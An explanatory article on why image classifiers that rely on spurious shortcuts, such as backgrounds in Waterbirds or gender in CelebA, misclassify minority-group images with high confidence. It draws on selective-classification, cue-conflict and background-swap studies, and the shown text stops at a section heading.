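# Why image classifiers that rely on shortcuts are confident when they misclassify minority-group images

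## What is a confident minority-group error?

A confident minority-group error occurs when an incidental cue in a picture, such as the background, points to the wrong label and an image classifier outputs that label with high probability (say, 95% rather than 55%). An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list.

A *shortcut* is a cue that matches the label in most of the training images but does not determine it. Researchers more often call it a spurious feature. The *core feature* is what does determine the label, such as the bird's body when the task is to distinguish kinds of birds. Shortcuts occur in ordinary photo collections without anyone adding them deliberately. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give examples from ImageNet, a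 large labelled collection that researchers use to train many vision models. Most of its "butterfly" pictures also contain flowers, and most of its "tench" pictures contain a fisherman holding the fish. They also cite pneumonia-detection networks that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays.

The problem has several names, some of which appear in the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

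### Two datasets and their groups

Much of the research uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photos in one collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.

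A *group* is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the shortcut, so each dataset has four. In a *majority group* the shortcut agrees with the label, and in a *minority group* it does not. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives these counts:

| Dataset | Group | Status | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | majority | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | minority | 184 | 2,255 |
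| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | minority | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | majority | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | varies by paper | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | majority | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | majority | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | minority | 1,387 | 180 |

Some papers assign the Waterbirds image counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, list the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.

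Minority-group errors are easier to measure on Waterbirds than on CelebA. The minority groups in Waterbirds hold 240 of its 4,795 training images, so a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training set right. Because the images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, the test set can split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA can't be balanced this way because its images are ordinary photographs. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

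Gender is also an odd shortcut. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) points out that only the blond class carries the correlation, since blond people in CelebA are nearly all women, while non-blond people are about half women and half men. (The same paper notes that some of the hair labels are wrong.) Papers therefore disagree about whether non-blond women are a minority group. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) counts them as one because "woman" suggests "blond". *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) counts them as a majority group, which fits better with their 44% share of the training set. Both papers treat blond men as a minority group, and errors on blond men are the ones that matter for this topic.

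### From scores to probabilities

The usual way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training images. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. ERM counts every image equally, regardless of its group, and the 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images in that average.

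A network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the *logit*, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters:

probability of the true label = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = logit of the true label − logit of the other label

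The *margin* *m* is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a negative margin means it is wrong. *Confidence* is the softmax probability of the predicted class. With two classes, confidence depends only on the absolute value of the margin, so a strongly negative margin means a confident mistake.

Definitions of the margin vary a little. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines confidence as half the log-odds of the predicted class. The margin is this confidence, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. A logit difference of −4 is therefore a margin of −2, but images rank in the same order on both scales.

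To measure how a classifier does on minority images, researchers compute its accuracy in each group and report the lowest figure, the *worst-group accuracy*, which can be far below the average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with ERM on both datasets. On Waterbirds, its average test accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the average was 94.8% and the worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, equivalent to 74 correct answers on the 180 blond men. The Waterbirds average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so getting four in ten waterbirds on land wrong lowers it by less than half a point.

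Minority-group errors become more common as the shortcut becomes more strongly correlated with the label in training. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* compares versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy under ERM was 84.4% when the background matched in 70% of training images, 71.3% at 95% and 30.3% at 100%.

### A wrong label and a high probability

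Explaining a confident error means explaining both why the network chooses the wrong label, which depends on the sign of the margin, and why it gives that label a high probability, which depends on the margin's size. Accuracy depends only on the sign. If worst-group accuracy is 60%, the network mislabels 40% of the images in that group, but it could be giving those wrong labels a probability of 51% or 99%.

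In a simple two-class example, the margin is the score for the true label, and it is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part. The core part is always +1, because the bird always indicates the true label. The shortcut part is +5 when the background agrees with the label and −5 when it conflicts.

| Image | Core part | Shortcut part | Score | Predicted label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
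| Majority | +1 | +5 | +6 | true | 99.8% |
| Minority | +1 | −5 | −4 | wrong | 98.2% |
| Conflicting background, no bird | 0 | −5 | −5 | wrong | 99.3% |
| Bird, no background | +1 | 0 | +1 | true | 73.1% |

On the minority image, the bird lowers the model's confidence in the wrong label only from 99.3% to 98.2%, although the odds drop from about 148 to 1 to 55 to 1. The softmax is nearly flat at its ends, so a step of one logit that moves an undecided image from 50% to 73% moves this one by about a percentage point. Anyone who sees only the 98.2% has no reason to suspect that the bird favored the correct label. For the confidence to fall below 73%, the core part would have to lie between 4 and 6, nearly canceling the shortcut.

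A sum of two parts describes a real network reasonably well on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues compared a trained network's logits on the original test images with its logits on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. Adding the bird-only and background-only logits gave a good approximation of the logit for the whole image, which they call *logit additivity*. They also found that the core part is present even when the network's prediction is wrong. A network that classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly on the original images got 93.7% right when the same birds were on a plain grey background. The last row of the table shows the same pattern, with a modest contribution from the bird being enough for a correct prediction once the background is removed.

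The example's values, +1 against 5, represent images that the classifier mislabels. In the logit comparison, the bird-only logits correlated more strongly with the full logits than the background-only logits did, and the classifier labeled most minority images correctly. So the typical Waterbirds image has a larger core part, relative to its shortcut part, than the example does.

Theorists often build artificial data with the same structure. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) generates inputs from a noisy core block, which depends on the label, and a noisy shortcut block, which depends on the cue. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the same proportions as the table. Its core coordinate centres on 1 or −1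 and its shortcut coordinate on 5 or −5, and the signs of the two centres match in 90% of the training data. A classifier that added the two coordinates would give the true label an average score of 6 on majority inputs and −4 on minority ones.

The two-part sum applies to new images. For training images, the sum has a third part that comes from memorization. This is how an ERM network can correctly classify nearly all of its minority training images and still fail on new ones.

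If the shortcut part is ±1.2 instead of ±5, the majority image scores 2.2 and the minority image −0.2. The first is still classified correctly and the second incorrectly, so accuracy doesn't change, but the wrong label now gets a probability of only 55%. An explanation of a confident error therefore has to cover both why the network relies more on the background than on the bird, and why the imbalance is so great or the scores are so large.

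Part of the confidence may simply reflect how often the shortcut and the label occur together in the training set. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) argue that ordinary training calibrates a disease classifier to how common the disease was in the training set among patients with the shortcut and among patients without it, so that its stated probabilities match those frequencies. Of the 3,554 Waterbirds training images with a land background, 98.4% show a landbird. A classifier that used only the background and was calibrated to these frequencies would label a waterbird on land "landbird" with 98.4% confidence. In CelebA, 98.0% of the men in the training set are not blond, so a calibrated classifier that used only gender would label a blond man "not blond" with 98.0% confidence.

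Those figures are as high as the one in the worked example, and reliance on the shortcut is enough to explain them. But background frequencies cannot explain everything, because the image also contains the bird, which determines the correct label. Moreover, only 85.2% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds, so a 99% prediction of "waterbird" for a landbird on water needs further explanation. How confident real networks are on such images has to be measured.

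Kina and Petersen's own experiment suggests that the network still contains the core information. They recalibrated the output of an ERM-trained network and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In cases where the shortcut misleads, AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. TheFIRST value is well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, which means that the ranking was mostly backwards before recalibration.

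Confident errors matter in practice because a common safeguard relies on confidence. A hospital might let a classifier decide an X-ray when its confidence is at least 80% and send the rest to a doctor. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network that uses the drain as a shortcut will tend to miss patients who have the fluid but no drain yet, who are still waiting for treatment. If it classifies such a patient as healthy with 98.2% confidence, the X-ray never reaches the doctor. A threshold above 98.2% would catch this error, but it would also send the doctor every correctly classified X-ray with a score below 4. Jones and colleagues found that the worst-performing groups contain a disproportionate number of these confident errors.

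## How confident are these errors when measured?

Jones and colleagues measured confident errors by testing the hospital safeguard, which researchers call *selective classification*. *Coverage* is the share of images that the classifier answers because its confidence reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise accuracy on the remaining predictions if errors tend to be less confident than correct answers.

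Tracking a single group's accuracy in this way shows how confident that group's errors are. If the errors have low confidence, a modest threshold removes most of them and the group's accuracy rises quickly. If they are about as confident as the group's correct predictions, the threshold removes both at similar rates and accuracy barely changes.

### Withholding the least confident predictions

Jones and colleagues trained ERM networks on three image datasets and two text datasets. They used a ResNet-50 for CelebA and Waterbirds, a DenseNet-121 (another standard image network) for chest X-rays, and BERT, a language model, for the text.

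| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Smallest training group | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 of 4,795 | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs or not | Support device | 5,467 of 112,100 | mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | 2,446 of 269,038 | mixed |
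| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | rises slowly |

CheXpert-device is a dataset version of the chest-drain example. Jones and colleagues selected training images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, so that in 90% of them the presence of a support device, such as a chest drain, matches the presence of fluid. The smallest group is X-rays that show fluid but no device, including those of patients still waiting for treatment.

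Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell, because more confident predictions within the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The Stanford AI Lab reports gains of at most 10 points on these three datasets, until coverage is so low that the few remaining predictions give noisy estimates. A stricter threshold would therefore improve the X-ray classifier's average accuracy at a hospital but do little for the untreated patients.

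MultiNLI is the mildest case. When the classifier made predictions only on the half of the examples where it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. This cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the second-worst.

It's hard to say why the datasets differ. The differences can't all be attributed to the shortcuts, because the networks and the length of training also differ. Training took 300 passes through the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA, and at most three for the X-rays and the text.

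### Where the errors lie on the margin scale

Jones and colleagues also plotted histograms of the margins for each dataset as a whole and for its worst group. They measure margins in half log-odds, so an error with a margin of −1 has a confidence of 88.1%, one at −2 has 98.2% and one at −3 has 99.8%. The worst-group histograms are consistently further to the left, and many errors have margins well below zero. On CheXpert-device, the worst group's histogram has roughly the same shape as the overall one but is shifted to the left. On Waterbirds, it is also wider than the other groups' histograms.

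A group with more errors will tend to have a larger number of confident errors, even if its errors are no more likely to be confident than those of other groups, so the histograms need a baseline. Jones and colleagues constructed one, which they call a *group-agnostic reference*. At each threshold, it keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real classifier does, but selects them at random regardless of group. The fraction of correct predictions kept is then the same for every group, and so is the fraction of errors kept.

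Suppose a classifier gets 890 of 900 majority images and 60 of 100 minority images right. At some confidence threshold, it keeps 760 of its 950 correct predictions (80%) and 25 of its 50 errors (50%). The group-agnostic reference would keep the same percentages in the minority group, which gives 48 correct predictions and 20 errors, for an accuracy of 70.6%. If the real classifier keeps 30 correct minority predictions and 22 minority errors, its accuracy there is 57.7%. The lower accuracy means that minority errors rank higher in confidence than majority errors, or that correct minority predictions rank lower than correct majority predictions.

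Real classifiers fell substantially short of the reference on the worst group. They were even further from what Jones and colleagues call the Robin Hood reference, which distributes the same totals to make the groups' accuracies as close as possible. In the example above, this would leave the minority group with all 60 correct predictions and only 15 errors, an accuracy of 80%.

The shortfall can arise without any special process that makes minority errors confident. Jones and colleagues prove that it appears at every threshold if the worst group's margins have the same bell-like shape as everyone else's but are shifted to the left. (The logarithm of the density must be concave, as it is for a Gaussian.) CheXpert-device comes close to this case. The two-part sum also predicts a shift, since changing the shortcut part from +5 to −5 lowers every score by 10 without changing the spread.

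They also derive a condition that any classifier must meet to match the reference at all thresholds, assuming the worst group's accuracy is above 50%. Near a margin of zero, where predictions are withheld first, the ratio of the other groups' density to the worst group's can't exceed the ratio of their error rates. If the other groups have a 2% error rate and the worst group has 40%, the worst group's density near zero must be at least 20 times theirs. Simulations with Gaussian margins rarely met this condition.

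### Why 50% accuracy is the dividing line

On CelebA the worst group started below 50% accuracy, and a theorem by Jones and colleagues connects this to the falling curve. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of a group's images whose margin is at most *t*, and let *τ* be the threshold. The remaining correct predictions have margins of at least *τ* and the remaining errors have margins of at most −*τ*, so

accuracy at threshold *τ* = (1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (1 − *F*(*τ*) + *F*(−*τ*))

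The theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean *μ* and *left-log-concave*, which means the logarithm of *F* is concave to the left of *μ*. Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions and equal mixtures of two Gaussians of the same width all qualify. For a group with such a distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy is at least 50% when the classifier answers everything, and never improves accuracy if it starts below 50%.

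The proof compares how fast errors and correct predictions drop out. When the threshold rises slightly, the fraction of remaining errors that drop out is proportional to *f*(−*τ*)/*F*(−*τ*), where *f* is the density of the margins. The fraction of remaining correct predictions that drop out is proportional to *f*(*τ*)/(1 − *F*(*τ*)). Accuracy improves if the fraction is larger for errors. Because the distribution is symmetric, the expression for correct predictions equals *f*(2*μ* − *τ*)/*F*(2*μ* − *τ*), so both expressions are values of *f*/*F* at points 2*μ* apart.

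Left-log-concavity means that *f*/*F* decreases from left to right. If *μ* is positive, the point for errors lies to the left of the point for correct predictions, so errors drop out faster. If *μ* is negative, the order is reversed and errors drop out more slowly. This argument applies when the threshold is at least |*μ*|, and a short extra step covers lower thresholds.

Two Gaussian groups show the effect. Both have margins with a standard deviation of 2, but one has a mean of +1 and the other a mean of −1:

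| Threshold *τ* | Minimum confidence | Coverage, either group | Accuracy, mean +1 | Accuracy, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 65.9% | 75.9% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 37.5% | 82.2% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 18.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

In the group with the negative mean, more than four in five predictions with at least 98.2% confidence are wrong. If that group is a small part of the test set, raising the confidence threshold for accepting predictions can still raise average accuracy, and someone who monitors only the average would conclude that the threshold works.

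The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. Accuracy in their worst groups starts above 50%, but the margins are skewed to the left (skewness −0.30 and −0.33), so there is a longer tail of confident errors than symmetric margins would give. As the confidence threshold rises, accuracy in these groups first rises and then falls. Suppose, for example, that a classifier gets 60 of 100 images right. A threshold of 88% might leave 45 right and 20 wrong, an accuracy of 69%, and a threshold of 98% might leave 15 right and 12 wrong, an accuracy of 56%. The 88% threshold removes the less confident errors. Raising it to 98% removes mostly correct predictions, because the remaining errors are far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues leave open what conditions produce such a curve in general.

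The same study also included networks trained with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. These networks had similar margin histograms for the worst group and for the whole dataset, and worst-group accuracy rose consistently with the threshold. However, group DRO needs a group label for every training image. The comparison with ERM is also confounded by other training settings, because the group DRO networks for Waterbirds used a learning rate 100 times lower and a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) 10,000 times higher.

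Wrong labels in the test data can also make correct predictions look like confident errors. With group DRO, accuracy in two MultiNLI groups dropped at low coverage. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label. Nothing similar is known about the blond men in CelebA, but some of that dataset's hair labels are wrong. If a man with brown hair were labeled "blond", a confident prediction of "not blond" would count as a confident error.

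### A second way to measure confidence

Softmax probability is only one measure of confidence, and another might expose the errors as uncertain. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with *Monte Carlo dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, normally only during training. Here they kept it on at test time, with each affected unit having a 10% chance of being off, and ran every example through the network 10 times. In the image networks they applied it only to the last layer. If the probability of the predicted label hardly changed between runs, the prediction counted as confident. (The exact measure is one divided by the standard deviation of the 10 probabilities.)

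The results were similar but slightly worse. Worst-group accuracy again tended to fall on CelebA, did not rise consistently on the three mixed datasets, and rose slowly on MultiNLI. It dropped more on Waterbirds than it had with softmax confidence, and improved much less on the X-rays.

The two measures aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction with an extreme softmax probability looks stable under dropout partly because the softmax is flat there.

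### High probability and high rank

A confident error can have a high probability, or it can rank high among the classifier's predictions. These are different properties, and the curves of accuracy against coverage measure only rank. Jones and colleagues point out that the curves depend only on the order in which predictions drop out. Dividing every logit by the same number, as a correction called temperature scaling does, leaves that order unchanged in a two-class task:

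| Prediction | Score | Confidence | Confidence after dividing by 4 | Rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority image, correct | +6 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 1 |
| Minority image, wrong | −4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 2 |
| Minority image, correct | +1 | 73.1% | 56.2% | 3 |

Sending every prediction below 80% confidence to a doctor would catch the minority error after the division but not before it, while sending the least confident third would miss it both times.

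Conversely, if nearly every majority image gets a probability above 99.9%, an error at 98.2% is among the first predictions to be excluded as the threshold rises.

The falling curve on CelebA therefore shows that errors in the worst group tend to be more confident than correct predictions, but not that their probabilities are near 98%, as expected from a classifier that used only gender and matched the training set frequencies. The margin histograms are better evidence of how confident the errors are because they have an absolute scale. They show many errors with margins far from zero, though only for particular networks after particular amounts of training.

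### Confidence maps on artificial images

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender map confidence over the whole range of inputs, which is possible because the images in their dataset, Squares, are very simple. Each image shows a small red square on a plain background, with mild noise. The label depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.

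They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, from random weights on 800 images. In the symmetric version of the dataset, the background matches the label in 98% of each class's images, leaving eight training images in each minority group. The network classified all 800 training images correctly and reached 97.5% accuracy on a validation set with the same imbalance, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set was 1.8%.

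Delzer and Bender then generated new images on a grid, varying the square's brightness along one axis and the background's along the other, and colored each point by the network's output. The boundary between the two predicted labels ran almost parallel to the square's axis, so the label depended on the background and barely changed with the square's brightness.

If the score depends only on the background, a minority image gets the same confidence as a majority image with the same background. The conflict between the two cues doesn't lower confidence, because the network uses only one of them. Squares is therefore a more extreme case than Waterbirds, where the bird contributes to the score even when the prediction is wrong.

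The other version of Squares is asymmetric. Bright backgrounds appear with both labels, in 25% and 49% of all images, while dark backgrounds appear with dark squares 25 times as often as with bright ones. Worst-group accuracy was 12.0%, and the network misclassified nearly all bright squares on dark backgrounds. But on bright backgrounds, where the background alone does not determine the label, the network's confidence did depend on the square and was lower for dark squares whose brightness was close to that of the other class.

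The maps show confidence as color saturation, so readers can see where it is high or low but can't read a probability from them. The dataset is also tiny, and its shortcut is a very simple visual cue.

### What most papers report

Few papers report the probabilities that classifiers assign to their wrong answers on minority-group images. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to shortcuts. The alternatives it lists, such as the average of the group accuracies, also depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong. Recent work often uses the same kind of measure. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares training methods by worst-group and average accuracy on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

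Some papers measure confidence for a different purpose. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on nearly identical sets of CheXpert X-rays to test whether relying on a shortcut makes a network more confident and whether the confidence appears in earlier layers. It measures confidence at each stage with small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers. The shortcut in this experiment matches the disease label perfectly, so the training data for the shortcut-reliant network contain no minority images. The comparison can show whether a shortcut raises confidence in general, but it does not measure the probability given to a wrong label on a minority image.

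## What happens when the shortcut and the object are made to disagree?

Minority images in ordinary photo collections can differ from majority images in more than the shortcut. The blond men in CelebA may be older than the blond women, or photographed in different light, and either difference could cause a network to mislabel them. Researchers can rule this out by editing a picture so that only one cue changes. If a network labels a bird correctly on water but incorrectly after researchers replace the water with forest, the new background caused the error, because the bird is the same.

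In the two-part example, this edit lowers the score from +6 to −4, and the size of the shortcut part is half of that drop. As long as the two parts add up, an experimenter could measure the shortcut's strength on each image by recording the network's probability before and after the edit, but the best-known experiments recorded only the predicted label.

### The shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant

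In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created images in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture, the repeating surface pattern of skin, fur or material, and called them *cue-conflict* images. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes ResNet-50.)

They started with 160 photos of objects, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 photos of textures, three per category. The texture photos were usually close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and often showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side, for manufactured objects. They kept only photos that all four of their test networks classified correctly. They then used a technique called style transfer to merge object photos with texture photos. Each merged image matches the object photo in layout and the texture photo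 in the statistics of its local patterns, both measured by a neural network's internal features. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images. The percentages below count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

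| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is a usable shortcut on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. The true label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They also repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. When shape and texture disagreed, this model chose the shape in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures. The two models had the same architecture, so the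 original preference for texture must have depended on the training data.

The scoring used only labels, but the paper's opening illustration gives the probabilities from a ResNet-50 for one cat with elephant skin:

| Image | Highest probabilities |
|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant 81.4%, indri 10.3%, black swan 8.2% |
| Ordinary cat photo | tabby cat 71.1%, grey fox 17.3%, Siamese cat 3.3% |
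| Cat shape with elephant skin | Indian elephant 63.9%, indri 26.4%, black swan 9.6% |

Adding the cat's shape lowered the probability of "Indian elephant" by 17.5 percentage points, but the cat classes gained almost nothing. The three classes listed for the merged image add up to 99.9%, which leaves about 0.1% for the other 997 ImageNet classes, including every kind of cat. The lost probability went to the indri (a lemur) and the black swan, which were also the most probable classes after "Indian elephant" for the image of the skin alone.

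With two classes, a network with 63.9% confidence would be nearly undecided. Here, if the cat counts as the true object, the margin is below −5, which in a two-class task would mean more than 99% confidence. With many classes, several wrong labels can share the probability, so an error can have moderate confidence even when the true label is far behind. Geirhos and colleagues chose this single image as an illustration, so it can't show how common such margins are.

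### The same object on a different background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, swapped backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. An outlining algorithm cut each object out of its photo. To get clean backgrounds, they removed the rectangle around the object and filled the hole with repeated strips of the surrounding scene. They then pasted the objects onto these backgrounds in several ways:

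- *Mixed-Same* uses a background from another image of the same class.
- *Mixed-Rand* uses a background from a randomly chosen class.
- *Mixed-Next* uses a background from the next class on the list, so the background always points to the same wrong label.

Other versions contain only the object or only the background. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and another trained only on the nine broad classes had these accuracies:

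| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The nine-class network classified 43.6% of the images correctly without seeing the object, compared with 11.1% for random guessing, so it had learned a good deal about backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues measure the harm as the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which they call the *BG-gap*. It is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the nine-class network. Across ten networks, it ranged from 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and from 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Finer class distinctions and larger training sets explained little of the difference between the two kinds of training.

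Some backgrounds matter more than these averages indicate. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. This is a worst case, because the most damaging background can be chosen separately for each object. The most misleading insect background made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

About 35% of the unedited test images needed their background for a correct classification, while few were misclassified because of it. The background helps far more often than it hurts, so training favors classifiers that use it.

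Xiao and colleagues recorded accuracy and predicted labels, not probabilities. They also did not test people. They argue that people can recognize the objects in most ImageNet pictures, and so rely on backgrounds less than networks do.

### Errors caused by the edit

A network may misclassify an edited image just because it looks unlike anything in the training set. The cut-out may have a ragged edge, or the lighting on the object may not match the scene. Mixed-Same controls for this because its images have the same defects but a background of the right class.

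Without the Mixed-Same control, a comparison of the original images with Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of misleading backgrounds. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 19.9 points of accuracy between those two sets, but 13.9 of them were already lost on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds came from the right class. Only the remaining 6.0 points were lost between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The network trained on nine classes lost 6.4 points on Mixed-Same and a further 14.3 on Mixed-Rand, so most of its drop occurred when the backgrounds no longer matched the class.

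Tests of the object alone have the same problem, because a plain black background is also unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore places each cut-out object on neutral backgrounds of black, white and random noise.

The main comparison using cue-conflict images has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, although the 80 images with matching shape and texture could have provided one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that both people and networks found many of the cue-conflict images hard to recognize. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on these images, allowing all 1,000 labels. On average, the top prediction matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. About three quarters of the predictions matched neither, and the usual shape and texture percentages leave those out.

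If style transfer makes an image look unlike any class, the predicted probabilities may spread across classes for that reason alone. A network's confidence on a cat with elephant skin may therefore differ from its confidence on a natural minority-group image.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) avoids the problem by using unedited images, and it records confidence. It identifies the dominant texture for each predicted class and compares images that contain this texture with images that don't. Average confidence was higher when the texture was present, by up to 40%. This supports a link between texture and confidence in ordinary photos. But unedited images don't allow the texture to be changed while the object stays the same. Images with the dominant texture may also show the object more clearly, which could raise confidence too.

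### Which wrong label does the network choose?

A drop in accuracy could mean that the new background counted as evidence for a particular wrong label, or just that it made the object harder to recognize. Checking which wrong labels the classifier chose can separate these explanations. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset well suited to this check, with 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions, produced each image as a whole. Because the training and test images come from the same generator and, unlike those in Waterbirds, have no pasted edges, editing artifacts are less of a concern.

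In the version called O2O-Hard ("one-to-one"), each breed has its own usual background in training. That background accounts for 97% of the breed's images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed show a beach. In the test set, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed:

| Breed | Usual training background | Test background | Breed usually on that background in training |
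|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

The network's most common confusion was labeling a dachshund in snow "Labrador", as we would expect if it treats snow as evidence for that breed. If the background merely interfered with recognition, the network might instead mistake the dachshund for whichever breed it most resembles. Lynch and colleagues also show a bulldog in the mountains that the network labeled "dachshund". Every breed has the same number of images, so a general preference for the most common class can't explain the pattern.

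The classifier still relied partly on the dog when the background conflicted with it. A ResNet-50 that Lynch and colleagues trained with ERM, starting from ImageNet weights, correctly classified 71.3% of the O2O-Hard test images, although every background had been paired with a different breed in training. On new images with the training backgrounds, its accuracy was 98–99%.

Lynch and colleagues report only labels, but their design could be used to test where the confidence comes from. In the one-to-one versions, each breed's usual background never appears with another breed in training, so a classifier that used only the background and matched the training frequencies would be 100% confident. The "many-to-many" versions pair two breeds with two backgrounds in equal proportions, so the same classifier would give each breed 50%. If training frequencies explain most of the confidence, errors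 in the many-to-many versions should be much less confident. The same kind of ResNet-50 scored between 53.1% and 83.8% on those versions, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether its errors were less confident.

### The dispute over texture bias

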